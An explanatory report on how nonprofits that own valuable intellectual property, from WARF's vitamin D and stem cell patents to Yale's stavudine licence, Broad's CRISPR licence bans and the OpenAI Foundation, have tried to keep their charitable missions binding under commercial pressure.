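# Nonprofits that own valuable intellectual property: what has kept their missions binding under commercial pressure

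## What does it mean for a nonprofit to own valuable intellectual property?

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners. Many nonprofits are charities, with a stated public purpose, and a few charities own patents, software, brands or AI models worth far more than they spend in a year. University foundations hold patents on professors' inventions. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and the OpenAI Foundation controls the company that makes ChatGPT. Such property can pay for a lot of charitable work, but it also attracts people who want to sell it, license it or build a business on it, and their plans may not suit the nonprofit's purpose.

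### Charities and their purposes

The central rule for nonprofits is that they can make money, even a lot of it, but cannot distribute the surplus to the people who control them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the non-distribution constraint in 1980. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* describes it as a way for managers to commit themselves to using profits for the charitable purpose, since they cannot pocket them. American tax law has its own version of the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations*, a tax-exempt charity must pursue purposes from a list that includes science, education and testing for public safety, and none of its net earnings may go to private individuals. It may still pay reasonable salaries.

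A charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, meaning the mission set out in its founding documents. Nonprofit Law Blog's *An OpenAI-Inspired Nonprofit Law Story* illustrates this duty with a fictional charity that warns people about vaping. The charity accepts $2 million from a bereaved parent to make a documentary, then puts the finished film into a for-profit joint venture, where investors add $8 million. Some of the investors then propose a different film, a romance whose hero runs an e-cigarette company, and line up another $10 million for it. The charity's contribution is now $2 million out of $20 million, or 10%, although it still manages the venture.

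The charity's legal position stays the same even as its percentage stake shrinks. Charitable money paid for the film, so the charity holds it in charitable trust. According to the second part of the Nonprofit Law Blog story, the film may serve only the purpose for which the charity raised the money, and that restriction still applies in the joint venture unless the venture paid fair market value for the film. The board can refuse the romance and risk losing its investors and filmmaker, sell its stake at full price, or step down as manager while keeping the restrictions in force.

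In the United States, a state's attorney general supervises charities because a charity has no owners to do so. The attorney general can review a large transfer of charitable assets and sue to protect those assets.

### The property and the ways to make money from it

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from filing. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. Copyright covers the expression in a work, such as the text of a book or the source code of a program. It lasts much longer than a patent, but anyone may write a different program that does the same job. A trademark is a name or logo that identifies the source of a product, and it can last for as long as the owner uses it and controls the quality of the products sold under it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have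 it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output. In practice they are mostly trade secrets, and how far copyright covers them is unsettled. A company can sell a model's answers over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot make them secret again.

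These differences matter to an owner who wants to keep a technology out of use. A patent owner can generally stop others from using an invention for twenty years, even if they invent it independently, though anyone can read how it works. The owner of a secret AI model can decline to release it but cannot stop a competitor from training a similar one.

The most common way to earn income from intellectual property is to license it. The owner keeps the property and lets someone else use it, typically for an upfront fee and a royalty on sales. An exclusive licence, which goes to only one party, usually brings in more because the licensee is also paying for freedom from competition. The owner can also set conditions, such as a field-of-use restriction, which limits the purposes for which the licensee may use the property. An owner that sells its intellectual property outright gets the money at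 once but gives up control over how the property is used, except through any promises the buyer makes in the contract.

A nonprofit can also sell its future royalties, an option between licensing a patent and selling it. Suppose a patent will bring in $50 million a year for ten years. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay about $307 million today for those royalties. The nonprofit gets money it can spend or invest now, and the investor takes the risk that the drug or device sells badly. The nonprofit still owns the patent, but the investor will usually want a promise that it won't loosen the terms of the licence.

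A nonprofit can instead build a business on the property through a subsidiary that it controls. Eldar and Ørberg sort these businesses into two models. Some nonprofits own a company for income to give away, while others hope to keep a commercial company faithful to a social aim by owning it. American law restricts business ownership by private foundations, which are typically charities funded by one donor, but places few limits on other charities. A foundation that owns more than 20% of a business and doesn't sell the excess in time faces a tax of up to 200% on that excess, with an exception for certain companies that it owns outright.

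In a spin-out, the nonprofit sells all or much of its property to a for-profit company, often one it set up itself. Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), lawyers at Morrison & Foerster who advise on such deals, write that the company can pay with cash, its own shares, a loan note, a share of revenue, or a licence that lets the nonprofit keep using what it sold. One of their examples is First Street Foundation, which sold a majority stake in its climate-risk analytics firm in a transaction valued at $21 million. A nonprofit that takes shares benefits if the company succeeds, but may have very little influence over what the company does.

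### Public benefit corporations

The company that receives the intellectual property in a spin-out is often a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public aim in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit that the charter names.

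That duty is weaker than it sounds. A director satisfies it by making any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). The people the public benefit is meant to help cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty.

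Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but for thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on what a PBC's directors owe. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarises the first decision, issued on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC, needed money, and two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85% (*Delaware Chancery*, 2026). Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, mainly arguing that they had not looked properly for a better price. The court dismissed the claims. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), a PBC's directors must balance that aim against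 others.

So the form allows directors to put a mission ahead of the price but does little to require it. At MPower, that freedom protected a transaction that gave the company to its lenders. Santos and colleagues also recommend the form because it softens bad publicity when a charity's work moves into a business.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

Control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors or to veto decisions. Cash-flow rights are a claim to part of the profits or sale proceeds. In a simple company each share carries some of both, but a company can separate them by giving all the votes to one class of shares. At the clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds the votes and a different nonprofit receives the profits. At the British coffee company Cafédirect, a nonprofit has little or no claim on the profits but holds a "golden share" that lets it veto fundamental changes.

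Suppose that a nonprofit owns 26% of a company's shares and appoints every director, as the OpenAI Foundation did after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The directors consider withholding a product, which would reduce the company's value by $1 billion. The nonprofit would bear $260 million of that loss, and the other shareholders, who in this simplified version have no say in the decision, would bear $740 million.

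Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, worked out how such a split affects decisions. Their condition, slightly rearranged, is that a controller with a fraction α of the cash-flow rights will accept a cost C to the company's shareholders whenever

B > αC

where B is what the controller alone gains from the decision. A sole owner (α = 1) would withhold the product only if doing so were worth more than $1 billion to it. The nonprofit with 26% will do so if the mission gain is worth more than $260 million. The effect grows quickly as the stake shrinks. Take a controller whose private gain from the worse of two projects equals 3% of that project's value. With half the cash-flow rights, it will pass up the better project only if that project is less than 3% better. With a tenth, it will pass up a project that is up to 27% better.

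Bebchuk and colleagues had family conglomerates in mind, and they saw this as a defect because the controller enriches itself at other people's expense. The same arithmetic looks more attractive when the controller pursues a mission instead of private gain, since a small stake means it bears only a small share of any profit it gives up. But $260 million is still a lot of money to a charity. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the OpenAI Foundation's directors can steer its share of the profits to causes they favour, so they also lose something when it forgoes profit. The other shareholders would lose $740 million, which gives them a strong reason to resist.

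Fried and Reiter's larger worry is that people who control a company without owning much of it will damage the mission as well as the investors. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which was never a nonprofit. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and accepted a board controlled by independent directors who choose their own successors and guard the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

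The ice cream dispute is a useful warning about relying on formal powers, because the directors had the right to decide about the licence but could not enforce their decision. However, a single dispute is weak evidence for a general rule, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Where the pressure comes from

The need for capital is probably the most important source of commercial pressure. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, because a share is a claim on profits. If donations and loans won't cover the cost of developing its property, it has to create a for-profit company that can sell shares, and then it needs the investors to keep funding that company. Eldar and Ørberg argue that this dependence gives minority investors leverage regardless of the voting rules. The vaping charity's investors, for example, could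 stop investing even though the charity held every vote that mattered.

Staff who hold equity add to the commercial pressure. A nonprofit cannot offer its employees shares, as for-profit rivals can, and Santos and colleagues list this among the reasons for spin-outs. Once employees have equity, their savings depend on the company's growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), from the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees, suppliers and others with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders".

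The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" and blamed ordinary shareholders for it. In their account, each shareholder knows that one vote will not decide a takeover, so even a scrupulous one sells to the bidder who promises higher profits from dirtier business. Boards anticipate this and adopt the dirtier business themselves. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but not against superstakeholders who also want profit. The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on one episode, the return of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman days after the nonprofit's board fired him in 2023.

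Reliance on a single licensee or customer is a less visible problem. The directors know what losing the contract would do to the budget, so they can adjust their plans to suit that company even if it never asks them to.

A charity that sells property to a business must receive at least fair market value, and Santos and colleagues advise an independent valuation and a committee of directors with no stake in the deal. The rule stops insiders from buying charitable property cheaply, but people who favour a sale can also use it to argue that a charity must get full value for its assets. The vaping film, for example, may be worth little as a documentary and a great deal as a romance. If the board sells, it must seek the higher figure, in Nonprofit Law Blog's view, subject to any restrictions on the film, and this can make keeping the film for the mission look like waste.

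The argument proves less than its users suggest, because the fair value rule governs the price at which a charity may sell and doesn't require it to sell. A restriction on use also legitimately lowers an asset's market value. If a film may be used only to warn people about vaping, its fair value is what a buyer would pay for it with that restriction.

### Three kinds of mission

How much these pressures matter depends on the mission. A mission to spend money well is mostly compatible with commerce. The trust that controls The Hershey Company uses its income to support a school, and the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk funds medical research, among other purposes. Fried and Reiter observe that both need their companies to keep earning, which is roughly what the other investors want. Disputes can arise over risk or how much profit to reinvest, but higher profits generally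 provide more money for charity.

A nonprofit that uses its intellectual property to widen access gives up revenue when it charges less than it could, or when it licenses many firms although one would pay more for exclusivity. But each success brings in users, who may generate revenue. The nonprofit can also count those users and report the number to donors.

A mission to hold a technology back has none of these consolations. It succeeds when the organisation does not sell a product, so every success forgoes revenue, and the amount grows as the technology becomes more valuable. Nobody can count the harms that did not happen. The organisation may also need the lost revenue to pay for its next round of research. And the sacrifice may achieve little because, as Fried and Reiter warn, rivals without such a mission will rush to take up the profitable opportunities that one firm abandons. These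 problems make it the hardest of the three missions to keep. Some refusals may pay for themselves, since a reputation for caution can attract customers, but those refusals are poor evidence of what the organisation would do when caution is expensive.

Here, a mission is binding if it made the organisation give up money or growth it could have had. Judging this means asking whether the mission and the income really conflicted, who had the power to decide, and what the organisation gave up. If the vaping charity turned down the romance, the conflict would be plain, the board would have made the decision as manager, and the charity would have given up its share of a possible hit and perhaps the investors' support.

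Real cases are often harder to judge, because the parties have reasons to keep a conflict private. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled theirs out of public view for about two decades, when an outsider could hardly have told whether the mission was costing Unilever a great deal or nothing.

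## What did university patent foundations do with lucrative patents?

For much of the twentieth century, most American universities stayed out of patenting. The economist Bhaven Sampat attributes this to a fear of compromising the public side of academic research, since a university that sells rights to its discoveries has a reason to keep them from people who won't pay. Some inventors still wanted their patents to earn money for science. They and their allies set up separate nonprofits to own the patents, negotiate with companies and pass the proceeds to researchers, so that a university could receive the income without managing the patents itself.

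### The Research Corporation

Frederick Cottrell, who taught chemistry at Berkeley, founded the Research Corporation in 1912. He had invented the electrostatic precipitator, a device that uses high voltage to pull dust and acid mist out of factory smoke. He hoped to give the profits to an academic institution, but according to Falk both the University of California and the Smithsonian Institution declined because they did not think profits fitted their missions. Cottrell also had doubts about universities owning patents, because he expected that one success would set them competing for more and that scientists would start to keep secrets.

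The Research Corporation was legally a company with shares, which its directors bought for about $10,000 as a charitable act. The corporation bought the shares back at the same price three years later, so it had no outside owners, and it never paid a dividend. Cottrell planned to license the precipitator and give away the royalties. But inexperienced engineers could not build the device reliably, so the foundation had to start designing and making precipitators itself. The profits helped pay for Robert Goddard's rocket experiments and Ernest Lawrence's first large cyclotron.

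The foundation's sales of precipitators reduced air pollution and funded physics research. Because its mission and income rarely conflicted, its early history is weak evidence of how it would have handled a conflict. From the 1930s it also patented and licensed inventions on behalf of universities, for a share of the royalties. *Patenting and Licensing University Inventions* (Mowery and Sampat, 2001) attributes its eventual withdrawal from that role to changing federal policy towards philanthropic organisations and the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980.

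### Steenbock's patents

The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) faced a sharper conflict with its first invention. In 1923 Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, found that ultraviolet light could add vitamin D to food. Vitamin D prevents rickets, which softens and deforms children's bones, but the usual source was cod-liver oil, which children hated.

*Patenting University Research* (Apple, 1989) gives several reasons for Steenbock's decision to patent his irradiation process. He feared that somebody else would patent it and overcharge for it, and he wanted royalties for research and control over quality and advertising. An older Wisconsin colleague, Stephen Babcock, had refused to patent his test for the butterfat in milk, and manufacturers' badly made copies had discredited it for a time. Soon after Steenbock announced his discovery, a Chicago drugstore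 was selling "Bottled Sunshine", supposedly irradiated olive oil, at $1.25 a bottle.

Steenbock also wanted to protect Wisconsin's dairy industry from margarine, which with added vitamin D would have been a cheap and nutritious rival to butter. One colleague called this his primary reason for patenting. So from the start the patents served both the public's health and the prosperity of an industry whose goodwill the university needed, and these two purposes could conflict.

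Quaker Oats, worried by research linking oatmeal to bad teeth and weak bones, offered about $1 million for the rights to Steenbock's process. According to *Steenbock and the Patenting of University Science* (Walters, 2019), written by WARF's own historian, Steenbock refused because he had patented the process to protect his state and did not want to sell his science to a corporation. He was willing to give the patents to the university, but its regents had earlier let a vitamin A application come to nothing and were again slow to act. In 1925 nine alumni contributed $100 each to create WARF, which would own and license the patents and invest the royalties. A university committee would decide which research to fund with the returns.

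Steenbock, a professor, turned down $1 million in the 1920s, but his patents eventually earned WARF much more. WARF gave Quaker an exclusive licence for cereals in 1927, at $5,000 a year rising in steps to $60,000, and licensed other uses to other companies. Walters, working from WARF's audits, puts the total royalties from Steenbock's patents at about $14 million (Apple gives $20 million). The trustees pressed Steenbock to take 15% of the net income because they thought other inventors would not bring their patents to WARF if he got nothing.

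### What WARF refused to license

WARF turned away a good deal of business. Its *Get the Sunshine In* lists makers of chewing gum, tobacco, beer, whiskey, pillows and bed sheets among the rejected applicants. WARF licensed mainly makers of staple foods and five drug companies, tested products in its own laboratory and reviewed licensees' advertisements. George Haight, WARF's president, told Time that a dishonest foundation could have made three or four million dollars in a couple of years. He was answering antitrust charges at the time, and strictness also protected the value of WARF's seal of approval, but this is still fair evidence that the mission cost WARF some income.

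WARF became less strict as it lost its hold on the market. A patent owner's refusal keeps a product off the market only while there is no substitute for the patent, and other companies found ways to make vitamin D. When a trade magazine praised vitamin D beer in 1936, WARF's board considered demanding a retraction. Steenbock advised against it, saying that WARF could no longer afford an "ultra-idealistic attitude" and might as well supply the vitamin if drinkers wanted it in their beer.

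Competition also did some good. WARF's irradiated milk cost more than ordinary milk, while a rival's cheap concentrate added vitamin D at no extra cost to the customer. In 1936 the trustees reminded themselves that they had set out to treat "the milk of the masses" and would never do so at a premium price. WARF introduced its own concentrate the next year, which helped both its finances and poor children.

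The trustees resolved at their first meeting that no licensee could irradiate fats, meaning margarine, without the university's explicit approval. A week later Steenbock wrote to Haight, "I do not like the injection of bias by the foundation." He offered to give up his share of the money in return for a veto, but the trustees did not give him one. Walters presents Steenbock's objection as a change of heart, but Apple describes him as supporting the ban for years afterwards, and in 1941 he testified that WARF had been "unsympathetic" to margarine. The ban lasted until a wartime butter shortage in 1942, apart from some foreign licences that British food regulators required.

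Even F. B. Morrison, a Wisconsin professor who generally opposed patenting, accepted the ban, reasoning that people could get vitamin D from other foods. The argument was weakest for poor families, whose children suffered most from rickets and who bought margarine because it was cheaper than butter.

### How WARF lost the vitamin D patents

WARF sued a California company, Vitamin Technologists, for infringement, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held all three patents in the suit invalid in *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (1945). Two of them claimed so much, including the effect of sunlight, that the public could not tell where the monopoly ended. The third was invalid because Steenbock had waited too long to claim the invention.

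WARF's lawyers defended the margarine ban to the judges by arguing that margarine makers might have made fraudulent claims, but WARF already policed the advertising of its other licensees. All three judges found the ban contrary to the public interest and said that it would have justified denying WARF an injunction even if the patents had been valid. UW-Madison says that WARF lost the patents because of margarine. That is a slight exaggeration, since the judges relied on patent law, though the ban clearly didn't help WARF.

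Meanwhile the Justice Department had joined another suit over the patents, in Chicago. It charged WARF with conspiring with 16 companies to suppress competition, limit the potency of vitamin D in enriched foods and keep prices unreasonably high. It cited vitamin D that cost 15 cents to make and sold for between $3.35 and $10.80. Haight admitted to tight control but said only control could protect the public from fraud.

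The Supreme Court declined to review the California decision in October 1945, and in January 1946 WARF dedicated its three remaining vitamin D patents to the public. The main patent had already expired in August 1945, so WARF lost less than it might seem.

WARF kept up the margarine ban for some seventeen years and gave up margarine royalties to do so, but the ban mainly protected the dairy industry. Dairy farmers had great influence over the legislature that funded the university, and milk producers came to supply about half of WARF's royalties from Steenbock's inventions. WARF's trustees probably saw protecting dairy as loyalty to Wisconsin. The ban is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants a nonprofit to hold a technology back, because a foundation that is free to refuse a profitable licence for a good reason can also refuse one for a bad reason.

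### The embryonic stem cell patents

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. WARF obtained patents on the cells themselves as well as his method, so researchers in the United States needed its permission even if they had derived their cells independently. Geron, a California company that had helped pay for the work, received exclusive commercial rights to several cell types. WARF sued in 2001 when Geron sought rights to more, and the settlement left the company with exclusive rights to nerve, heart and pancreatic cells.

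WARF first charged academic scientists $5,000 for a supply of cells, then cut the price to $500. Companies paid far more, reportedly $75,000 to $400,000 up front, plus annual fees. Many scientists complained that the terms slowed their work. In July 2006 two advocacy groups, the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights and the Public Patent Foundation, asked the Patent Office to re-examine three of the patents. They argued that earlier work on mouse cells had made Thomson's step obvious.

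WARF loosened its terms in January 2007. Companies could now sponsor stem cell research at a university without buying a licence, and scientists could share cells with one another more freely. The following year the Patent Office upheld the patents in narrower form. The consumer group kept challenging one of them until 2014, when a federal appeals court dismissed its case because the group had suffered no injury of its own.

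The new terms helped scientists and cost WARF little, because academic fees were small and WARF kept its claim on companies that developed products. The challenge probably sped up the change, since the new terms came only six months later, although scientists' complaints might eventually have produced the same result.

### What the Bayh-Dole Act requires

WARF also influenced the law under which other universities came to hold patents. In 1968 it signed an agreement with the federal health department that let it patent and license inventions made at Wisconsin with the department's money. WARF says the terms of the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 are very similar, and its patent counsel spent years lobbying for the Act. ITIF's *The Bayh-Dole Act's Role in Stimulating University-Led Regional Economic Growth* (2025) explains that the Act replaced the separate patent policies of each federal agency with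 a single policy and allowed universities to keep the inventions they made with federal money.

A researcher first reports an invention to the university, which must tell the funding agency, normally within two months. The university then has up to two years to decide whether to own the invention. If it does, it must apply for a patent, normally within a year. If it doesn't, the government can take ownership. Even when the university keeps the patent, the government gets a free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention for its own purposes.

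The agency can also use a power called march-in to require the owner to license other companies if, for example, the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, or if health needs are going unmet. No agency used this power in the Act's first four decades.

Some rules apply only to nonprofits. A nonprofit needs the agency's approval to assign its American rights in the invention, unless the new owner is an organisation that manages inventions as one of its primary functions. This exception fits bodies like WARF, which must then meet the same conditions as the nonprofit. The nonprofit must share royalties with the inventor, though the Act sets no percentage. After paying the inventor and the costs of managing the invention, it must spend the balance on scientific research or education. It must also give small businesses preference when choosing licensees.

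Suppose a university collects $10 million from a patent, spends $2 million on legal fees and staff, and pays the inventors $3 million. It must spend the remaining $5 million on research or education, and cannot use it to build a football stadium.

These rules govern where the money goes in much more detail than who gets the invention. A university needs permission to sell a patent to a drug company, but not to give that company an exclusive licence for the patent's whole life, which is commercially close to a sale. The original Act limited how long a large company could hold an exclusive licence, but Congress removed the limit in 1984. The Act's stated aims include making inventions available to the public, but the main way to enforce that aim against a reluctant owner is march-in, which an agency has to choose to use.

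### Most patents earn little

University patenting grew quickly under the Act, from about 350 patents a year in 1980 to about 3,300 in 2004, although the rise had begun in the 1960s. Income was much more concentrated than patenting. By 1985 WARF had obtained 448 patents and licensed 203 of them, and Apple reports that only 100 had earned more than they cost. Ten patents produced 90% of the royalties.

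Most universities had no patent like Steenbock's. A 2013 Brookings Institution study, cited by Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), found that 84% of universities with licensing offices did not earn enough to cover the offices' costs. The eight highest earners took about half of all university licensing income in 2012. Legal costs across these institutions rose from $50 million in 1993 to $335 million in 2014. The Los Angeles Times (1990) had already quoted an observer who said that most universities with significant patent income owed it to "just one hit".

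These losses affect the mission because an office that has lost money for years will be reluctant to accept less for a valuable patent, and an exclusive licence usually brings in the most. Nonprofit Quarterly argues that losses push universities towards the highest bidder. That seems plausible, although a university could instead treat its licensing office as a public service, like a library, and stop expecting it to pay for itself. The National Academies' *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011) found no consensus about the effects of university licensing, even after three decades of experience with the Act.

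### Yale and stavudine

Yale researchers found that a compound called stavudine worked against HIV, and Yale licensed its patent exclusively to Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the drug as Zerit. By the end of the 1990s, the license was bringing Yale around $40 million a year, most of the university's licensing income.

In early 2001 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières asked Yale to allow generic versions of the drug in South Africa, where few patients could afford the brand-name version. Yale replied that its exclusive licence left the decision to Bristol-Myers Squibb. Students then campaigned for a change, and William Prusoff, one of the researchers behind the discovery, publicly supported them. In March the company announced that it would cut its price and would not use the patent to block generic versions in South Africa. Nonprofit Quarterly puts the price cut at 96%.

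Pressure from outsiders and one of the inventors changed how the licence worked in practice. This cost Yale little, because South Africa accounted for a tiny part of stavudine's sales and Yale went on collecting royalties from rich countries. The company had more reason to fear the precedent, since patients elsewhere might ask why they were paying so much more. The case shows that a university can give way on access where the money is small. A request from the students for cheap stavudine in the United States would have been a harder test, because more royalties would have been at stake.

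The campaign led to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student network that presses universities to plan for access before they sign a licence. Nonprofit Quarterly says Harvard is one of the few universities to follow the network's lead, and notes that Harvard's endowment lets it accept less money for its patents. Universities later faced similar choices over CRISPR gene editing and Oxford's Covid vaccine.

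### The federal government's claim to a share

In 2025 the federal government began to press a claim to the value of university patents. In August the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard, accusing it of breaching its obligations under the Bayh-Dole Act and threatening to take over patents from its federally funded research. The next month he said the government should receive half the benefit from university patents on research it had funded.

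The effect on research budgets would depend on how the claim is calculated. In the example above, a claim to half of the $10 million would cost the university $5 million, all it had left for research and education. A claim to half of what remained after costs and inventors' shares would cost it $2.5 million. Either way, the university would have to earn more from each patent to fund the same research, giving it another reason to prefer the licensee who pays most.

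The Act gives the government a free licence but no share of royalties, so a general claim on university income would probably need new legislation. Agencies might instead try to negotiate terms grant by grant. *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department was already planning something similar for companies, requiring shares in seven of them as a condition of funding.

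Defenders of the Act have taken the threat seriously. C4IP (2025), a coalition that campaigns for strong patent rights, told the White House science office in December 2025 that weakening the Act would slow the development of federally funded inventions. In October 2026, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) argued against running federal research like a government venture fund. The question was still open that month, when *Google, Brought to You by the Bayh-Dole Act* (Inside Higher Ed, 2026) discussed why the American system of university licensing could be under threat.

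Supporters also say the public already gets its return through new products and economic growth. Palmer (2026) reports one large estimate of that return in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*. Such totals do not show who should receive the royalties, because some of the growth would have happened under other rules.

*Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* (Custer, 2026) describes a $29.2 million award from New York City towards a quantum laboratory at New York University, under a funding model that includes revenue shares for the city. A university can refuse such a deal much more easily than it can refuse a condition on all its federal grants.

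### Did separate foundations protect the mission or the income?

Separate foundations can protect income very well. WARF's trustees invested the royalties and normally gave the university only the returns. They made an exception once, during the Depression, to pay 29 professors whom the university might otherwise have laid off. According to Walters (2015), the endowment had reached $2.6 billion by 2015, or 185 times the royalties from Steenbock's patents. Most of this growth came from investing, and by the mid-1980s patents supplied only about a fifth of WARF's income.

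The strongest defence of WARF is that earning this money for research was its mission, or at least a large part of it. Steenbock wanted his patents to pay for research, and they did. WARF had given the university more than $150 million by 1986, and Apple credits it with much of Wisconsin's standing as a research university. The trustees and staff also defended the limits on how the money could be used. In 1964, university officials wanted to widen the permitted use of royalties from research and education to "university purposes", and WARF's managing director objected. Ross (1964), in *Letter from Ward Ross to W. H. Young*, called the change "very unwise".

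The record on access is much weaker. WARF turned away quack products and worked to get vitamin D into cheap milk. But it allowed vitamin D in margarine sold in the United States only under wartime pressure from the federal government, and it relaxed its stem cell terms after outsiders attacked the patents. Yale managed its patents through its own licensing office and behaved in much the same way, which suggests that legal separation made little difference to access. An arm's-length foundation can keep a university from spending patent income badly, but its trustees still decide what to charge and whom to refuse, usually with a budget in mind.

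Separation also made those decisions harder to see. WARF was legally distinct from the state university, so the public had no right to inspect its records, and critics accused WARF of profiteering more often than they accused the university. In the 1930s William Evjue, the editor of Madison's *Capital Times*, had to work out WARF's vitamin D earnings from Steenbock's personal tax returns.

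## Can licence terms carry a mission after the technology leaves?

In 2001 Yale said it could not allow generic stavudine because its exclusive licence left that decision to Bristol-Myers Squibb. A different contract could have kept the decision with Yale. A nonprofit can write parts of its mission into a licence, and the licensee must follow those terms while the licence lasts. This works only if the nonprofit notices breaches and is willing to act on them.

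### How a licence binds a company

A licence is permission with conditions. A company that ignores the conditions breaks its contract, and using a patented invention in a way the licence doesn't permit usually infringes the patent as well. The owner can then sue for damages or ask a court to stop the use.

A contract from December 2016 is a good example of the usual terms. The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, licensed patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to Editas Medicine, a company that develops treatments. This licence covers a DNA-cutting enzyme called Cpf1, and Editas has similar licences for Cas9, the better-known CRISPR enzyme. Editas had to file the contract with the stock market regulator, so the text is public in Editas Medicine's *Form 8-K* (2016), with many of the figures removed.

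The field-of-use restriction limits Editas's exclusive rights to preventing or treating human disease. Its rights for most other purposes are non-exclusive, so the Broad Institute can also license the technology to seed companies and makers of research tools.

Diligence milestones stop a company from taking an exclusive licence and leaving the technology undeveloped. Editas must make commercially reasonable efforts to develop and sell products, and reach agreed stages by agreed dates. If it expects to miss a date, it can send Broad an explanation and a new plan. The explanation cannot be a lack of money or a preference for developing something the patents don't cover. If Editas misses a milestone and cannot agree a new one with Broad, Broad can end the licence.

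The contract also has an access term for poor countries. Editas normally has the first right to sue companies that copy its products, but Broad has the final say on whether Editas may enforce the patents in a developing country. Broad could therefore let a local manufacturer sell a cheap version, a decision Yale had signed away. The clause gives patients no rights of their own, because Broad decides case by case. Harvard instead reserves the right to license its patents non-exclusively for humanitarian purposes in low-income countries, according to The Conversation.

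To check compliance, Broad has audit rights and receives an annual report on research, regulatory approvals and marketing. These reports mainly cover progress towards products, so they would probably reveal a neglected patent sooner than a forbidden experiment. Editas Medicine's *License Agreement* (2014), its first contract with Broad and Harvard, also required the company to give them a copy of every sublicence so that they could check its terms.

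Broad can give Editas written notice of a material breach and terminate the licence if Editas doesn't fix it within 105 days (45 for a missed payment). Broad can terminate at once if Editas challenges the patents or goes bankrupt. The rights then revert to Broad, Editas must stop using the patents, and sublicensees in good standing can ask Broad for their own licence.

Enforcement depends almost entirely on the owner. Under the 2014 contract, a sublicensee's breach counted as a breach by Editas, but Broad and Harvard could directly enforce only a few terms of a sublicence, such as those on insurance and patent challenges. A patient or farmer who is not a party to the contract generally cannot enforce any of its terms.

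Most of the licence terms end when the patents do. When the last valid claim expires, Editas gets a permanent free licence, and everyone else can use the invention too. If courts struck down all the patents, the terms would end sooner. Royalties can last longer, because Editas owes them for at least ten years after a product's first sale.

### Broad's bans on some uses of CRISPR

Broad added four bans to these ordinary terms. Editas may not use the patents for "human germline modification", which includes intentionally changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. The wording covers both laboratory experiments on embryos and attempts to create a baby. Editas also may not make gene drives, which bias inheritance so that a chosen gene spreads through a population of plants or animals. The other two bans cover sterile seeds and changes to the tobacco plant, except where researchers use tobacco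 as a model organism or to manufacture other products. Editas lists the same four exclusions for both its Cpf1 licence and its main Cas9 licence in its annual report for 2025, so the bans have survived for at least nine years.

Broad set similar limits for agriculture. In September 2016 it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto on condition that Monsanto not use it for gene drives, sterile seeds or commercial tobacco research. In *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, Broad's chief business officer, Rozen, explained that a gene drive might block the spread of malaria by mosquitoes but might also disrupt ecosystems. Sterile seeds could force farmers to buy new seed every year, and Broad's health researchers did not want to help sell tobacco. Seed World reports that the joint licences Broad offers with another seed company, Pioneer, also exclude gene drives and tobacco products for human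 use.

These bans are the closest the university cases come to a mission of holding a technology back, but they probably cost Broad little. According to Rozen, nobody had commercialised sterile seeds in the three decades since someone first proposed them, and federal agencies already oversaw many of the issues. The tobacco ban is the most likely exception, since cigarette companies have money and an interest in the plant. Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) note in *The rise of the ethical license* that licensees generally pay less when a licence restricts what they can do, but they don't estimate how much Broad gave up.

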